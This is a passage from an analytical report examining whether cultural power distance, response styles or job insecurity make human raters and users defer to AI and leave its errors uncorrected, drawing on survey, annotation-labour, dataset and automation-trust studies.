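Japan had the lowest acquiescence of all 26 countries in Harzing's 2006 study, along with the most disagreement and the most midpoint answers, although it should be among the more acquiescent countries if hierarchy or an "Eastern" culture made people agree. This result calls for caution because Harzing and colleagues later dropped their samples from Japan and France, where the respondents and data collection were not comparable with those elsewhere. Even without Japan, the 2006 study does not support a single Asian response style. Respondents in China and Hong Kong showed medium acquiescence, seldom used the end points and often chose the middle. India and Malaysia showed the reverse pattern on nearly every measure, although Malaysians of Chinese descent mostly fell between Malay Malaysians and respondents in China and Hong Kong. China and India have almost the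 same power distance score, so the index cannot explain why they differ.

Russia and the United States don't fit the theory either. Russia scores 93 on Hofstede's index, but Russian respondents disagreed often. The United States scores close to Britain, but agreement exceeded disagreement by much more among Americans than in Northern and Western Europe, and by about as much as in Southern Europe. Latin America and Northern Europe do fit the expected pattern, and a general theory can hold despite a few exceptions, but the exceptions here include China, India and the United States, which all supply many AI raters.

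### What happens when the question changes

If acquiescence is a general readiness to say yes, the same people should show it whatever form the question takes. *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles* (Smith, Vignoles and colleagues, 2016) tested this with 7,122 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 nations. Each person rated 19 statements, about half of them reversed, from "completely disagree" to "completely agree". They also read descriptions of 21 people, such as a woman who values new ideas and likes to do things her own way, and rated how similar each was to themselves. For this second kind of question, acquiescence meant a tendency to find everyone similar to oneself.

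About a quarter of the variation in acquiescence lay between cultural groups, both when respondents rated ordinary statements and when they rated how much described people resembled them. However, the groups and individuals who acquiesced differed between the two formats. With ordinary statements, acquiescence was higher in cultures that value harmony, similarity to others and openness to influence. With descriptions of people, it was higher in cultures that value self-reliance and consistency. Individuals who saw themselves as self-reliant and different from others were less likely to agree with the statements but more likely to say that the people described resembled them. Extreme responding was more stable, and the same people tended towards it in both formats.

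The study did not measure power distance. The nearest trait it measured was openness to influence, but one of the questions about it concerned asking one's family for advice, which is not quite the same as obeying a boss. The study still matters for AI feedback, because if the people who say yes to statements are not the same people who say yes to descriptions, we can't assume that they also approve a chatbot's wrong answers.

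Diamantopoulos, Reynolds and Simintiras (2006), in *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross‐national comparisons*, varied the wording, the type of scale and the answer categories, and also found that national differences in response style varied across formats. Response style also varies with the topic. In the 16 countries for which Van Dijk and colleagues could compare five topics, the average acquiescence score was 0.20 for questions about social inequality and 0.07 for questions about government.

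Harzing and colleagues looked for a response format that would reduce the problem. They first compared two surveys in 16 countries, one with a five-point scale and the other with a seven-point scale. Midpoint answers fell from 21% of the total on the five-point scale to 13% on the seven-point scale, and extreme answers fell from 28% to 23%. Agreement exceeded disagreement by about 57 percentage points on both scales. The surveys were a few years apart, and the first used undergraduates and the second MBA students, so the scale may not explain the whole change.

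Harzing and colleagues then had the MBA students read short scenarios about problems at work and rank the three best responses from a list for each. Ranking prevents acquiescence and extreme responding because nobody can rank every option first. To check whether it also gives a truer picture of national differences, they grouped countries by their answers. With rankings, the United States was closest to Ireland and Canada. With ratings of job features, it was closest to Malaysia, and about nine times as far from Britain as from Malaysia. The rankings matched much better with the country groups found in earlier research, which suggests that response styles had distorted the ratings. However, the rankings and ratings covered different topics, which may account for some of the improvement.

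Choosing between two AI answers is similar to ranking them, and a habit of giving high marks to everything does not affect which answer comes first. Acquiescence is therefore a greater danger for scores given to single answers, and for user satisfaction surveys, than for comparisons. Ranking does not prevent deference, because a rater who thinks the requester prefers a certain kind of answer can still rank it first.

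In all of these comparisons, countries differed less when people answered in English than in their own language. According to Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, people who answer in a second language show less acquiescence and less extreme responding, and choose the midpoint more often. Harzing and colleagues suggest that these respondents may lack the confidence to give a decisive answer. Native-language surveys may therefore exaggerate national differences in scale use among the many raters who work in English as a second language.

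### Agreeing with a statement and leaving an error alone

Agreeing with a survey statement is different from failing to correct a chatbot. Most survey statements have no correct answer, and a respondent who agrees with one usually has no evidence against it. To correct the England answer, a user has to notice the mistake, trust her own knowledge over the chatbot's and decide that the mistake is worth pointing out. Someone who agrees with vague statements about life and work may readily contradict a chatbot that gets a football score wrong.

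The two tendencies can have opposite effects. Suppose a form asks users, "Did you find any mistakes in this answer?" An acquiescent user is more likely to say yes, which would add complaints, while a user who defers to the chatbot is more likely to say no. If the form asks, "Was this answer correct?", both are more likely to say yes, so the developer cannot tell them apart. A thumbs-down button gives an acquiescent user nothing to agree with.

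One of Harzing and colleagues' scenarios is much closer to the behaviour in premise 3. A manager with technical expertise is in a meeting with clients when her superior makes a mistake about the product. She can correct him politely, take the blame herself, or mention the right figures without referring to what he said. She can also stay silent and tell him later, send the clients full technical information afterwards, or do nothing. A manager who tells her superior later defers to him in public but still corrects the error. Someone who counted only objections during the meeting would miss this correction, much as a developer who counts only thumbs-down clicks misses the user who types that Spain won.

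People also keep quiet for reasons other than deference. Knoll and colleagues (2021) surveyed 8,222 people in 33 countries about why they stay silent at work. They distinguished fear, resignation, a wish to protect others, and selfish motives such as keeping useful knowledge to oneself. These motives were related to power distance, but also to uncertainty avoidance and institutional collectivism, and the differences between countries did not always match cultural stereotypes. Fear of a boss may have little to do with how people respond to a chatbot. Resignation applies more easily, since users in any country may not report a wrong answer if they doubt that anyone will read the complaint.

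## The rater's position: deferring to the employer or to the AI

A paid rater, unlike a chatbot user, has an employer who sets the rules and decides whether her work is acceptable, so she can defer to either the employer or the AI. Suppose she has looked up Euro 2024 and knows that Spain won, but still marks the answer that says England won as better. She may assume that the AI knows something she doesn't, or she may expect the reviewer to prefer the better-written answer, as he did last time. Her choice looks the same in the preference data either way.

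The two kinds of deference can also conflict. If a requester asks raters to find mistakes, a rater who wants to please the requester will search harder and challenge the AI more. Deference to the requester suppresses objections only when the requester seems to want something else, such as speed or agreement with other raters. It matters little for premise 5, about complaints after release, because ordinary users have no requester to please.

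### Who decides that a rating is correct

Several layers of checking often separate the rater from the requester. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) describes these layers at firms that label images for technology companies. Annotators label the images, reviewers confirm or correct the labels, and quality analysts check the result. Some firms add team leaders and project managers. Large clients sometimes give the same dataset to several firms and compare the results, and some firms subcontract parts of big projects. An annotator in doubt asks her reviewer, who may ask the team leader, who may ask the quality analyst. If nobody can answer, the question goes to the client, who has the final say.

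On online platforms, software enforces much of the deference to the employer. Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, studied three platforms on which Venezuelans label data. Workers received written instructions and had no way to send feedback to the requester. The platforms measured workers' accuracy by how well their answers matched what the requester expected. Most labelling software offered a fixed list of options, so a worker who thought all of them were wrong could not say so. The platforms paid by the task, but only once a worker had earned a minimum of $5 to $12, and workers banned before then lost the money.

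Not every requester selects raters for agreement. According to Chalkidis, Anthropic recruited early raters through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, chose the most prolific, and did not filter them by agreement. OpenAI did consider agreement when it chose its InstructGPT raters. Some vendors give workers ways to complain. Wang and colleagues report that Scale AI, which managed some of NVIDIA's raters, has staff who review pay disputes and a hotline for anonymous concerns. These may help a rater who hasn't been paid, but one who thinks the expected answer is wrong needs someone with the authority to change it.

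### What researchers saw at the firms

Miceli and colleagues spent several weeks in 2019 at a firm in Buenos Aires and another in Sofia, and did 24 interviews with annotators, managers and engineers. The Argentine firm employed about 200 data workers, mainly young people from very poor neighbourhoods, at the legal minimum wage of $1.70 an hour. The Bulgarian firm used about 60 refugees and migrants from the Middle East as freelancers and paid them per picture. When asked what quality meant, people at both firms said in various ways that it meant doing what the client expects.

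In one Argentine project, a prospective client wanted the team to classify vehicles at a petrol station but left the categories open. The workers were uneasy with this freedom and tried to guess which categories the client would value. A reviewer called Elisabeth recalled an earlier project in which she had felt certain of her interpretation, but when the client rejected it, she concluded that she had been wrong all along.

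Elisabeth changed her mind as well as her label, which is stronger deference than giving an expected answer to keep a job. This may have been reasonable, since whether a pick-up truck counts as a car is a matter of convention and the client knew what the labels were for. The client has no such authority over facts, such as who won a football match. Much of this fieldwork concerns categories that somebody has to choose, so it is weaker evidence about deference on factual errors, which a rater can check for herself.

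Miceli and Posada extended the research to Venezuela. Between 2019 and 2021 they collected 210 instruction documents and did 55 interviews with workers, managers and requesters. The Argentine firm in their paper appears to be the one in the earlier study, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other.

In Venezuela the pressure was explicit. One requester warned that people who gave low-quality answers would "be banned and not paid". A worker called Gonzalo said that in a task on hateful posts, the requester would not count "kick the latinos out" as hateful. He thought a Latino would read it differently, but said the requester would mark that answer wrong. Gonzalo therefore had a financial reason to record a judgement he did not share. Another worker, Cecilia, said that trainers had told her to think like a machine, not like a human.

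Workers also complied for reasons other than threats. The Argentine workers had salaries, and their written instructions contained no such warnings, but most said that when in doubt they would follow the requester, who knew what kind of system it was building.

One of the Argentine firm's tasks came close to measuring the behaviour in premise 3, the claim that deferential people challenge wrong outputs less. A client's model flagged posts on an online marketplace as inappropriate, and workers confirmed or corrected its decisions. Miceli and Posada describe the task but give no correction rate. Even a high rate would be hard to interpret, because the workers used the client's handbook. A worker who overruled the model by applying it was both challenging the AI and obeying the requester.

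Both studies are better at showing how pressure works than how common it is. Miceli and Posada found their Venezuelan interviewees through online workers' groups and personal referrals, which probably missed the most isolated workers. Miceli and colleagues chose firms that employ vulnerable people partly because they expected tensions over power to be more prominent there. Neither study measured power distance, and both ended before ChatGPT existed, so pay and conditions may have changed since. A later, larger comparison, *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America*, repeats Miceli and Posada's point that weak regulation in Venezuela lets foreign platforms impose rules that favor them.

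Not all the workers in the fieldwork simply obeyed. The Argentine workers organised to win fixed salaries and benefits, and later negotiated over remote work and health cover. Venezuelans warned one another about unreliable requesters and wrote Spanish guides to instructions that many could barely read in English. The guides explained how to avoid a ban, so this cooperation sometimes made workers better at giving the expected answer.

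### Compliance from fear of losing the work

A competing explanation to culture is that people who depend on their work for income do what the employer seems to want, wherever they grew up. Miceli and Posada report that the Venezuelan workers in their study earned about $20 a week on average, when the national minimum wage was about $1 a month. One of them, Olivia, had diabetes and paid for her own insulin. She thought catching the coronavirus would kill her, so she could not risk a job outside the home, and the platform was her only source of income.

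Suppose a platform pays ten cents per comparison and the expected answer wrongly favours England. A rater believes that choosing the Spain answer will raise her chance of a ban by one percentage point. If a ban would cost her $80, her average earnings over four weeks, then choosing Spain has an expected cost of 80 cents, the pay for eight comparisons. A salaried rater whose reviewer only changes the label loses nothing. The calculation would be the same for a Venezuelan and a Dane with the same earnings and alternatives.

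Fear of having their work rejected gives raters a reason to check it, which can improve the data when the expected answer is right. The same fear harms the data when the expected answer is wrong, or when raters have to guess it from clues such as an answer's length. Venezuelan workers encountered wrong expected answers often enough that they warned each other about faulty tasks that would mark correct work as wrong.

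Job insecurity and power distance are hard to separate because requesters send much low-paid work to poorer countries, which tend to have high power distance scores. In Miceli and Posada's study, the Argentine workers had salaries while the Venezuelans were paid by the task, and Hofstede's power distance scores for the two countries also differ, at 49 for Argentina and 81 for Venezuela. If the Venezuelans complied more, either difference could explain it.

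Raters in countries that score low on power distance also have reasons to keep quiet, as the reported job losses among Google's American raters suggest. People who aren't poor also defer to whoever pays them. An engineer at a computer vision company in Germany, another low-scoring country, told Miceli and Posada that his team bases its labelling requirements on what customers want, because "the client is the king".

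Some comparisons could separate the two explanations. Here, compliance means that a rater gives the answer the requester seems to expect despite knowing it is wrong.

| Comparison | If insecurity is the cause | If power distance is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Raters of one nationality, some with salaries and some paid by the task | Those paid by the task comply more | Both groups comply about equally |
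| Raters of different nationalities with equally secure contracts and pay | Nationalities comply about equally | Raters from high-scoring countries comply more |
| Items that count towards a rater's pay and record, and items that she knows do not | She complies less on the items that don't count | She complies about equally on both |
| Raters with the same nationality and contract but different personal power distance scores | Scores do not predict compliance | Higher scorers comply more |

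The first comparison works best if the researcher assigns contracts at random, since people who find salaried jobs may already be more confident. In the second, the pay has to be worth about the same relative to what each rater could earn elsewhere, because twenty dollars a week was a vital income in Venezuela in 2021 but would have been almost nothing in Germany.

Both explanations may be partly true. The threat of a ban might have a stronger effect on people who think a boss should not be contradicted. In that case, the gap between salaried raters and those paid by the task would be widest among people with high power distance scores. A study that varied only contracts, or only nationality, would miss this.

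### Judgements of offence in 21 countries

Studies that compare labels across countries have mostly looked for differences in values rather than deference, but one did test power distance. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2024), Davani, Díaz and colleagues recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions. Each participant rated how offensive 40 social media comments were on a five-point scale, then completed a questionnaire about their moral values. The researchers paid above the usual market rate and removed anyone who failed a check with five plainly inoffensive comments.

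Ratings differed clearly between regions. On a scale from 0 (not offensive at all) to 4 (extremely offensive), the average was 1.19 in the Arab countries and 1.13 in Latin America, but only 0.80 in Oceania and in the group of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam. Half of the participants received a written definition of extremely offensive language, which somewhat reduced the regional differences among them but did not eliminate them.

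Hofstede's power distance scores had no significant association with the ratings. China and India have almost equal scores, but their average ratings again differed widely, at below 0.6 in China and above 1.2 in India. A modest link is still possible, because with 21 countries a simple correlation must reach about 0.43 to be statistically significant. Davani and colleagues did find significant associations with four of Hofstede's other dimensions, including individualism and uncertainty avoidance.

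The moral questionnaire's Authority scale, which covers deference to legitimate authorities and the defence of tradition, is the closest the study comes to measuring personal power distance. It did not significantly help to explain the regional differences, but the scales for Care (avoiding harm to others) and Purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination) did. People who scored one point above their country's average on Care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive.

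Davani and colleagues found that individuals differ far more than countries do. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for regions. They conclude that moral values matter far more than geography, but the 39.5% includes everything that distinguishes one rater from another, such as a habit of using the ends of a scale, and moral values are only part of it. The estimated effect of a country's average Care score was larger than that of an individual's score (0.27 against 0.14), but it was not statistically significant and was much less certain, because there were only 21 countries.

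Differences between countries and regions accounted for about 8% of the variation between people. This falls between the low and high estimates for cultural values given above, so a rater's country is a weak predictor of how she will label a comment.

The study cannot show whether people correct an AI, because humans wrote all the comments and there was no right answer to check the ratings against. It is evidence that power distance does not have a large effect on one common kind of annotation when the pay is fair and the researchers have no preferred answer.

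### Judgements of AI answers

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and paid them £9 an hour. Participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models on subjects they chose. In the first round of each conversation, they saw up to four answers and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good, so participants had fewer expectations to comply with than most paid raters.

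Preferences varied by region. One of Meta's Llama models ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than in the whole sample, and a model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, because random groups of 100 participants also differed from one another in how they ranked the leading models. Rankings can't show general deference to AI, since adding ten points to every model's score would leave the order unchanged.

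The slider scores might reflect such leniency, but they would also reflect differences in how participants use the scale. Kirk and colleagues asked about age, education, religion, values and much else, but their survey as they describe it has no measure of power distance. They also planted no errors. Participants commented on what was good and bad in each conversation, and a researcher could search these comments for factual objections after establishing which answers were wrong.

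*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a paper by researchers at Meta, presents the much larger Community Alignment dataset, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Raters chose the best of four answers and explained 44% of their choices in writing. They earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on education and country. They went through training and attention tests, and auditors read their explanations. These conditions differ greatly from those on the Venezuelan platforms, so fear of losing a few dollars should matter less, but the quality checks still gave raters a reason to think about what the requester wanted.

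The same paper reports a separate survey of 15,000 people in these countries. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests, such as for help with public speaking, and chose among four short answers to each. Three answers represented different values, and the fourth was a Llama model's default answer. Preferences varied widely within every country, but the average pattern differed little between countries. One value scale contrasts traditional with secular values, and the researchers count deference to authority as a traditional value. But preferring an answer with traditional values is different from deferring to the AI that wrote it.

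Americans chose the default answer 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. This order is exactly the reverse of the countries' ranking on Hofstede's power distance index, where Italy scores 50. If deference to AI meant accepting the model's usual answer, people in countries with higher power distance should have chosen the default more often.

However, the pattern is only weak evidence against the cultural claim. The same model wrote all four answers, so people who rejected the default still accepted an AI's answer. The default answers also tended to express secular values and individual self-expression, which may have made them more popular in some countries. People choosing at random would pick each answer 25% of the time, and India's 35% is closest to that, so careless choices or awkward translations could explain part of the gap.

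Labelling a chatbot's reply unsafe is a more direct objection than preferring another reply. The DICES datasets, which Lora Aroyo and colleagues released in 2023, record such judgements of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. *DIASAFETY-CC* (Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar) reports that raters in the United States and India judged the larger set, DICES-990, while only Americans judged DICES-350. The data include each rater's age, gender, race and location, so researchers can compare the two countries but not people with different attitudes to authority.

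Ajayi and colleagues produced a small dataset by asking three volunteers from Nigeria and three from India to relabel 1,095 chatbot replies from an earlier project. In one example, a user makes a racist claim about police killings and the chatbot calls it a "genius argument". The original label was "safe", but all six volunteers chose "unsafe". Under the new labels, 959 replies were unsafe, compared with 501 under the original ones.

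Part of the increase comes from the method. The earlier project used software to label two of the five categories of reply. In the other three, the number of unsafe replies still rose from 263 to 513 out of 542. Ajayi and colleagues also called a reply unsafe if at least three of the six volunteers did. Under this rule, six people who each flagged half of the replies at random would together mark 66% as unsafe.

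Even so, these volunteers showed little reluctance to criticise a chatbot. They were unpaid, so they had no income to lose. Their instructions described what makes a reply unsafe, and they had to give a reason for each label. A wish to please the researchers could also have made them more critical of the AI. Only three volunteers came from each country, and most lived abroad, so the result is weak evidence about Nigerians or Indians in general.

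| Dataset | What people judged | Power distance | Correction of AI errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davani and colleagues | Offensiveness of human comments | National scores, plus a personal Authority score | Not recorded |
| PRISM | Quality of chatbot answers | Not recorded | Not recorded, though comments may contain objections |
| DICES | Safety of chatbot conversations | Not recorded | Safety labels only |
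| Community Alignment | Which of four AI answers was best | Not recorded | Not recorded, though explanations may contain objections |

None of these datasets measures both power distance and how many AI errors raters caught. Researchers could add national power-distance scores to the last three, but they would again be judging individuals by their country. A developer who used these datasets to give raters from some countries less weight would be correcting for a difference in deference that the datasets don't measure. Experiments in which people correct AI-suggested labels come closer to testing premise 3, because the researcher knows which suggestions are wrong.

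## Whether people treat machines as authorities

Premise 2 is that people treat the AI, or whoever supplies it, as the higher party, even though a chatbot can't dismiss them as a manager can or refuse to pay them as a requester can. For paid raters, the requester is an obvious candidate for the higher party. For someone using a chatbot at home, the premise holds only if she sees the chatbot itself, or the company that made it, as having higher status than she does.

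### Trust, reliance and deference

Trust is an attitude. *The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation*, by Chien, Lewis and colleagues, uses a common definition of trust as the expectation that a system will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Reliance is an act, such as copying a chatbot's answer into an essay. Deference is relying on a source because of its standing.

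Suppose a chatbot tells a user that England won Euro 2024. If she accepts this because the chatbot has been right about football twenty times before, she relies on it out of trust, and a few mistakes should make her more careful. A nurse who thinks her hospital's diagnostic software is poor may still defer to it, without trusting it, because nobody on the ward overrules it. A user can also trust a chatbot and still check its answers, as an editor checks a good reporter's copy.

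Most international surveys measure trust, and most experiments measure reliance. To demonstrate deference, a study would have to show that people keep accepting answers they have reason to doubt, or that they accept the same answer more readily from a source with higher standing.

### Why a machine might rank above or below its user

The argument that habits of hierarchy carry over to machines has two steps. The first is that people respond to computers with habits they learned from dealing with other people, a finding from research known as "computers are social actors". *Power Distance and Psychological Safety in LLM Counseling*, a Chinese experiment described below, builds on this research. The second step is that these habits differ between cultures. Chien and colleagues argue that people in high power-distance societies expect authority figures to be competent and well-meaning, and so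 watch them less closely. If such people see a machine as authoritative, they should trust its suggestions readily and check them less. A chatbot seems more likely than most machines to be seen this way because, like a teacher, it explains things fluently and has more information than its user on most subjects.

Someone who believes that everybody has a proper place in a hierarchy might rank machines below all humans, and so find it easier to correct a chatbot than an egalitarian would.

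A comparison of Chinese and American attitudes doesn't clearly support either side. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, asked people to imagine their ideal AI. European Americans cared more about controlling it, while Chinese respondents cared more about feeling connected to it and were more likely to want an AI that could influence people. China scores twice as high as the United States on Hofstede's power distance index, yet it was the Americans who wanted a clear hierarchy, with themselves at the top. The Chinese respondents' greater openness to influence counts against the reply. But Ge and colleagues attribute it to a view of people as connected to their surroundings, and a person can accept influence from a friend without regarding the friend as a superior.

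Some research suggests that people everywhere rank machines fairly low. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) reviews evidence that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake, and that they prefer systems that only advise, which is not how most people treat a superior.

### An imperfect target finder in three countries

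Chien and colleagues tested how people from different cultures use a fallible machine. They recruited 120 students at one university in each of the United States, Taiwan and Turkey, which have power distance scores of 40, 58 and 66. Each student supervised five simulated drones. When a drone reached its destination, the student saw a blurred picture and decided whether a particular target was in it.

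An automatic target finder helped the student by drawing a box around a suspected target. A red border meant high confidence and a yellow one meant lower confidence. A green border meant there was probably no target. The student could press a button to see a sharper picture after three seconds. She then chose whether to attack, and immediately learned if she was right.

The finder's red and green signals were right 80% of the time. The yellow signals were also right 80% of the time for half of the students, but only 20% for the other half. The researchers had seeded these errors, so they knew which suggestions a careful student would reject. They had told the students that the finder was fairly but not perfectly reliable. Each student did two ten-minute sessions, one with the drones flying twice as fast.

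Before the task, the Americans trusted automation most, averaging 3.69 on a five-point scale, followed by the Taiwanese at 3.48 and the Turks at 3.26. Yet the Turkish students checked the finder's suggestions least often, when they should have checked most often if trust led directly to reliance. They made 0.42 checks per decision, compared with 0.48 in the United States and 0.51 in Taiwan. The difference between the American and Taiwanese rates could easily be chance.

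Despite this, the three groups did not differ significantly in overall compliance, meaning how often they agreed with a red or yellow box. The finder's accuracy accounted for 77% of the variation in compliance, compared with 0.3% for country. Students in all three groups followed the finder much less when it was wrong more often. People treat a tool with a known failure rate this way, and the pattern is hard to reconcile with a general readiness to obey.

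The best evidence for a cultural difference comes from the decision each student made right after the finder's first failure. Students followed the finder when it was wrong (overreliance) in 33% of these decisions in the United States, 34% in Taiwan and 45% in Turkey. Turkey has the highest national power distance score of the three, so this result seems to support the claim about power distance.

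However, accepting more wrong suggestions does not by itself show deference, because carelessness can have the same effect. Suppose the finder marks ten targets, eight of them real. A deferential student attacks all ten. A careless student attacks seven roughly at random, including both false ones. Both students accept two wrong suggestions, but the careless one also rejects three correct ones. Deference should make people accept more suggestions, both right and wrong, while carelessness or poor eyesight should make them accept more wrong ones and fewer right ones.

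Chien and colleagues report how often students followed the finder after its first failure and how often students wrongly rejected its suggestion. As a rough check, we can use these figures to estimate the share of right and wrong suggestions that each group accepted.

| Decision after the first failure | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the finder | 56% | 65% | 62% |
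| Followed it and was wrong, as a share of all decisions | 33% | 34% | 45% |
| Share of wrong suggestions accepted (estimate) | 50% | 59% | 66% |
| Share of right suggestions accepted (estimate) | 68% | 74% | 53% |

The Turkish students accepted the most wrong suggestions and the fewest right ones, which suggests less accurate judgement rather than deference. Results from the full sessions support this. Turkish students made the right decision 76% of the time, compared with 82% for Americans and 80% for Taiwanese, and were less likely than either group to attack the real targets that the finder had marked. Chien and colleagues conclude that the Turkish students were no more compliant than the others but used the finder less effectively. They suggest that these students relied more on their own abilities than on the warnings.

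The comparison between Taiwan and the United States looks more like deference, since the Taiwanese students accepted somewhat more suggestions of both kinds. But these gaps are small enough to be due to chance, and the estimates come from rounded figures for a single decision in each session. The Taiwanese students also checked as often as the Americans, and with the more reliable version of the finder they checked more often than either other group.

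It is also hard to say which results would count against Chien and colleagues' theory, because it combines two ideas that predict opposite results. Besides power distance, they used a classification of cultures by the source of a person's self-worth. In "dignity" cultures such as the United States, self-worth comes from within, and people trust others until given a reason not to. In "face" cultures such as Taiwan, it depends on other people's opinions and on one's place in a stable hierarchy. In "honour" cultures such as Turkey, people have to defend their reputation and are slow to trust. Based on power distance, Taiwanese and Turkish students should check less than Americans, but the researchers used the other classification to predict that they would check more.

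In *Influence of Culture, Transparency, Trust, and Degree of Automation on Automation Use*, Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2020) studied groups of the same size from the same countries using an automatic route planner. They confirmed their prediction that people decide whether to use a system mainly based on what it shows about its reasons, and rely on trust when they lack that information. This could matter for chatbots, because users often have little information besides the answer itself.

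### What the same students thought about hierarchy

A companion paper by Chien, Lewis and colleagues, *Relation between Trust Attitudes Toward Automation, Hofstede's Cultural Dimensions, and Big Five*, further undermines the power-distance interpretation. It reports the students' own scores on CVSCALE, the questionnaire that measures Hofstede's dimensions in individuals.

| Measure | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
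|---|---|---|---|
| National power distance score | 40 | 58 | 66 |
| Students' own average power distance (five-point scale) | 1.73 | 1.96 | 1.56 |
| Checks per decision | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Overreliance after the first failure | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The Turkish students had the lowest average power distance of the three groups, although their country has the highest national score. All three averages are near the bottom of the scale, so most of these students rejected steep hierarchies. By the students' own answers, the group that overrelied most was the least accepting of hierarchy. A researcher with only the national scores would have concluded that acceptance of hierarchy made Turkish students check less and overrely more. Three countries are too few to support either conclusion, since they differ in many other ways. Chien and colleagues think the mismatch with Hofstede's scores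 may be due to the students' age, education and experience with automation. Response styles could also have shifted the averages, since people answer CVSCALE by agreeing or disagreeing with statements.

Comparing individuals avoids some of these problems. Across all 360 students, the correlation between power distance and trust in automation was 0.077, so one explains about 0.6% of the variation in the other. The correlation was 0.003 among the Americans and −0.113 among the Taiwanese, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

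Turkey was the exception. Turkish students who accepted hierarchy more tended to trust automation more, with a correlation of 0.206 (p = 0.024). This correlation is weak, explaining about 4% of the variation, and it is no longer significant at the usual level after correction for testing three countries separately. Among the same students, uncertainty avoidance correlated almost equally with trust, at 0.204. This might be a sign of acquiescence, a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, which would raise scores on all of these questionnaires.

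The Turkish result could also be real. Perhaps hierarchical habits carry over to machines only in some cultures, or only when an institution backs the automation. Chien and colleagues suggest something like the second explanation, in which Turkish participants would trust automation more if their organisation encouraged its use. If so, the students may have been deferring more to the organisation than to the machine.

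Premise 2 is also meant to explain behaviour rather than trust, so it would be more useful to correlate each student's power distance with how often she checked or accepted a false target. Chien and colleagues had collected both for the same students, but they left individual traits out of the paper on the target finder because these were not directly implicated in the students' performance. This suggests that power distance had no strong effect, although they give no figures for it.

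The experiment is better evidence about how people treat a fallible instrument than about how they treat a machine that talks like an expert. The finder put a box around a blurred car, whereas a chatbot explains its answer in confident paragraphs. The students also got feedback after every decision, so they could not miss the finder's mistakes.

### Pilots and automated cockpits

Surveys of airline pilots offer stronger support for a link between power distance and attitudes to machines. *National Culture and Flight Deck Automation* (Sherman, Helmreich and Merritt, 1997) reports a survey of 5,879 pilots from 12 countries. Answers varied widely between countries, especially about how much pilots liked automation. On average, the differences between countries were about four times as large as those between airlines in the same country. Pilots from countries with high power distance tended to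 like automation more and to be more willing to use it in all circumstances.

Pilots, like Hofstede's IBM staff, can be compared fairly across countries because they do similar work everywhere. They also know their machines well, so their enthusiasm is less likely to come from ignorance. However, the countries differed in more than power distance, and 12 countries are too few to separate its effect from that of collectivism or wealth. Helmreich, Wilhelm and colleagues, in *Culture, Error, and Crew Resource Management*, describe three cultures that affect behaviour in the cockpit: those of the pilots' profession, airline and nation. A pilot who says he prefers to use automation may be repeating what his airline teaches.

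Liking automation is also different from regarding it as a superior. A first officer who finds it hard to contradict his captain might welcome a machine that sounds the warning for him. He would then like automation because of the human hierarchy in the cockpit, while treating the machine as an ally or a tool. The survey recorded attitudes, so it doesn't show whether these pilots missed more of the automation's errors. Their liking for automation doesn't imply that they did, since the Turkish students trusted automation least and also checked it least.

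### AI authority in India

The most direct claim that people treat AI as an authority comes from a study in India, a country with a high power distance score. In *Because AI is 100% right and safe*, Kapania, Siy and colleagues (2022) interviewed 32 people and surveyed 459, and found that 79.2% of survey respondents accepted AI decisions. They define "AI authority" as AI's power to influence people's actions, which people see as legitimate even without adequate evidence of what the system can do.

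This is close to deference as defined here, because the acceptance does not depend on a record of good performance. Kapania and colleagues describe four attitudes that go with it: faith, forgiveness, self-blame and gratitude. Self-blame is especially relevant to feedback, because a user who thinks she asked the wrong question has no reason to click thumbs-down, even if she can see that the answer is useless.

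But the study covered only India and did not measure power distance, so it can't show that acceptance of hierarchy is the cause. Indians may also have had good experiences with technology, or expect AI to improve services that work badly now. Kapania and colleagues write that people in India see AI as something to aspire to, whereas most earlier research had studied more sceptical communities. Someone can be hopeful about AI without feeling inferior to it. The research also predates ChatGPT, so few participants can have caught a chatbot in an obvious mistake.

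Later surveys confirm that trust in AI is high in India. Open's *In AI India Trusts*, a magazine report on a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, puts the share willing to trust AI at 76% in India and 46% worldwide. People in emerging economies were much more trusting than those in developed ones. Emerging economies also tend to have high power distance scores, so either hierarchy or economic hope could explain this pattern.

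Ipsos (2026) found that 63% of Indian respondents fully trust AI to deliver without needing to verify the output, but concludes that many users treat AI as a valuable assistant and not as an infallible authority. These findings are compatible because people often leave an assistant's work unchecked, since checking it would defeat the purpose of having an assistant. Mistakes in unchecked work would go unreported whether users saw AI as an assistant or as an authority. However, reminding users who see AI as an assistant that they are in charge would do little to help, since they already think so.

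National culture may also matter less than respondents' demographics. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite research in which being male, young and well educated was strongly associated with positive attitudes to AI, while national culture played a secondary role.

### Handing over a role in 35 countries

A person could like using AI and still refuse to give it a position of authority. *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring whether people would give it one. It uses survey answers from 30,994 internet users in 35 countries, collected in the summer of 2023. Respondents said whether they would use an AI companion for help with daily tasks, talk to a chatbot about a minor mental health problem, let an AI teach their child, and let an AI doctor diagnose them.

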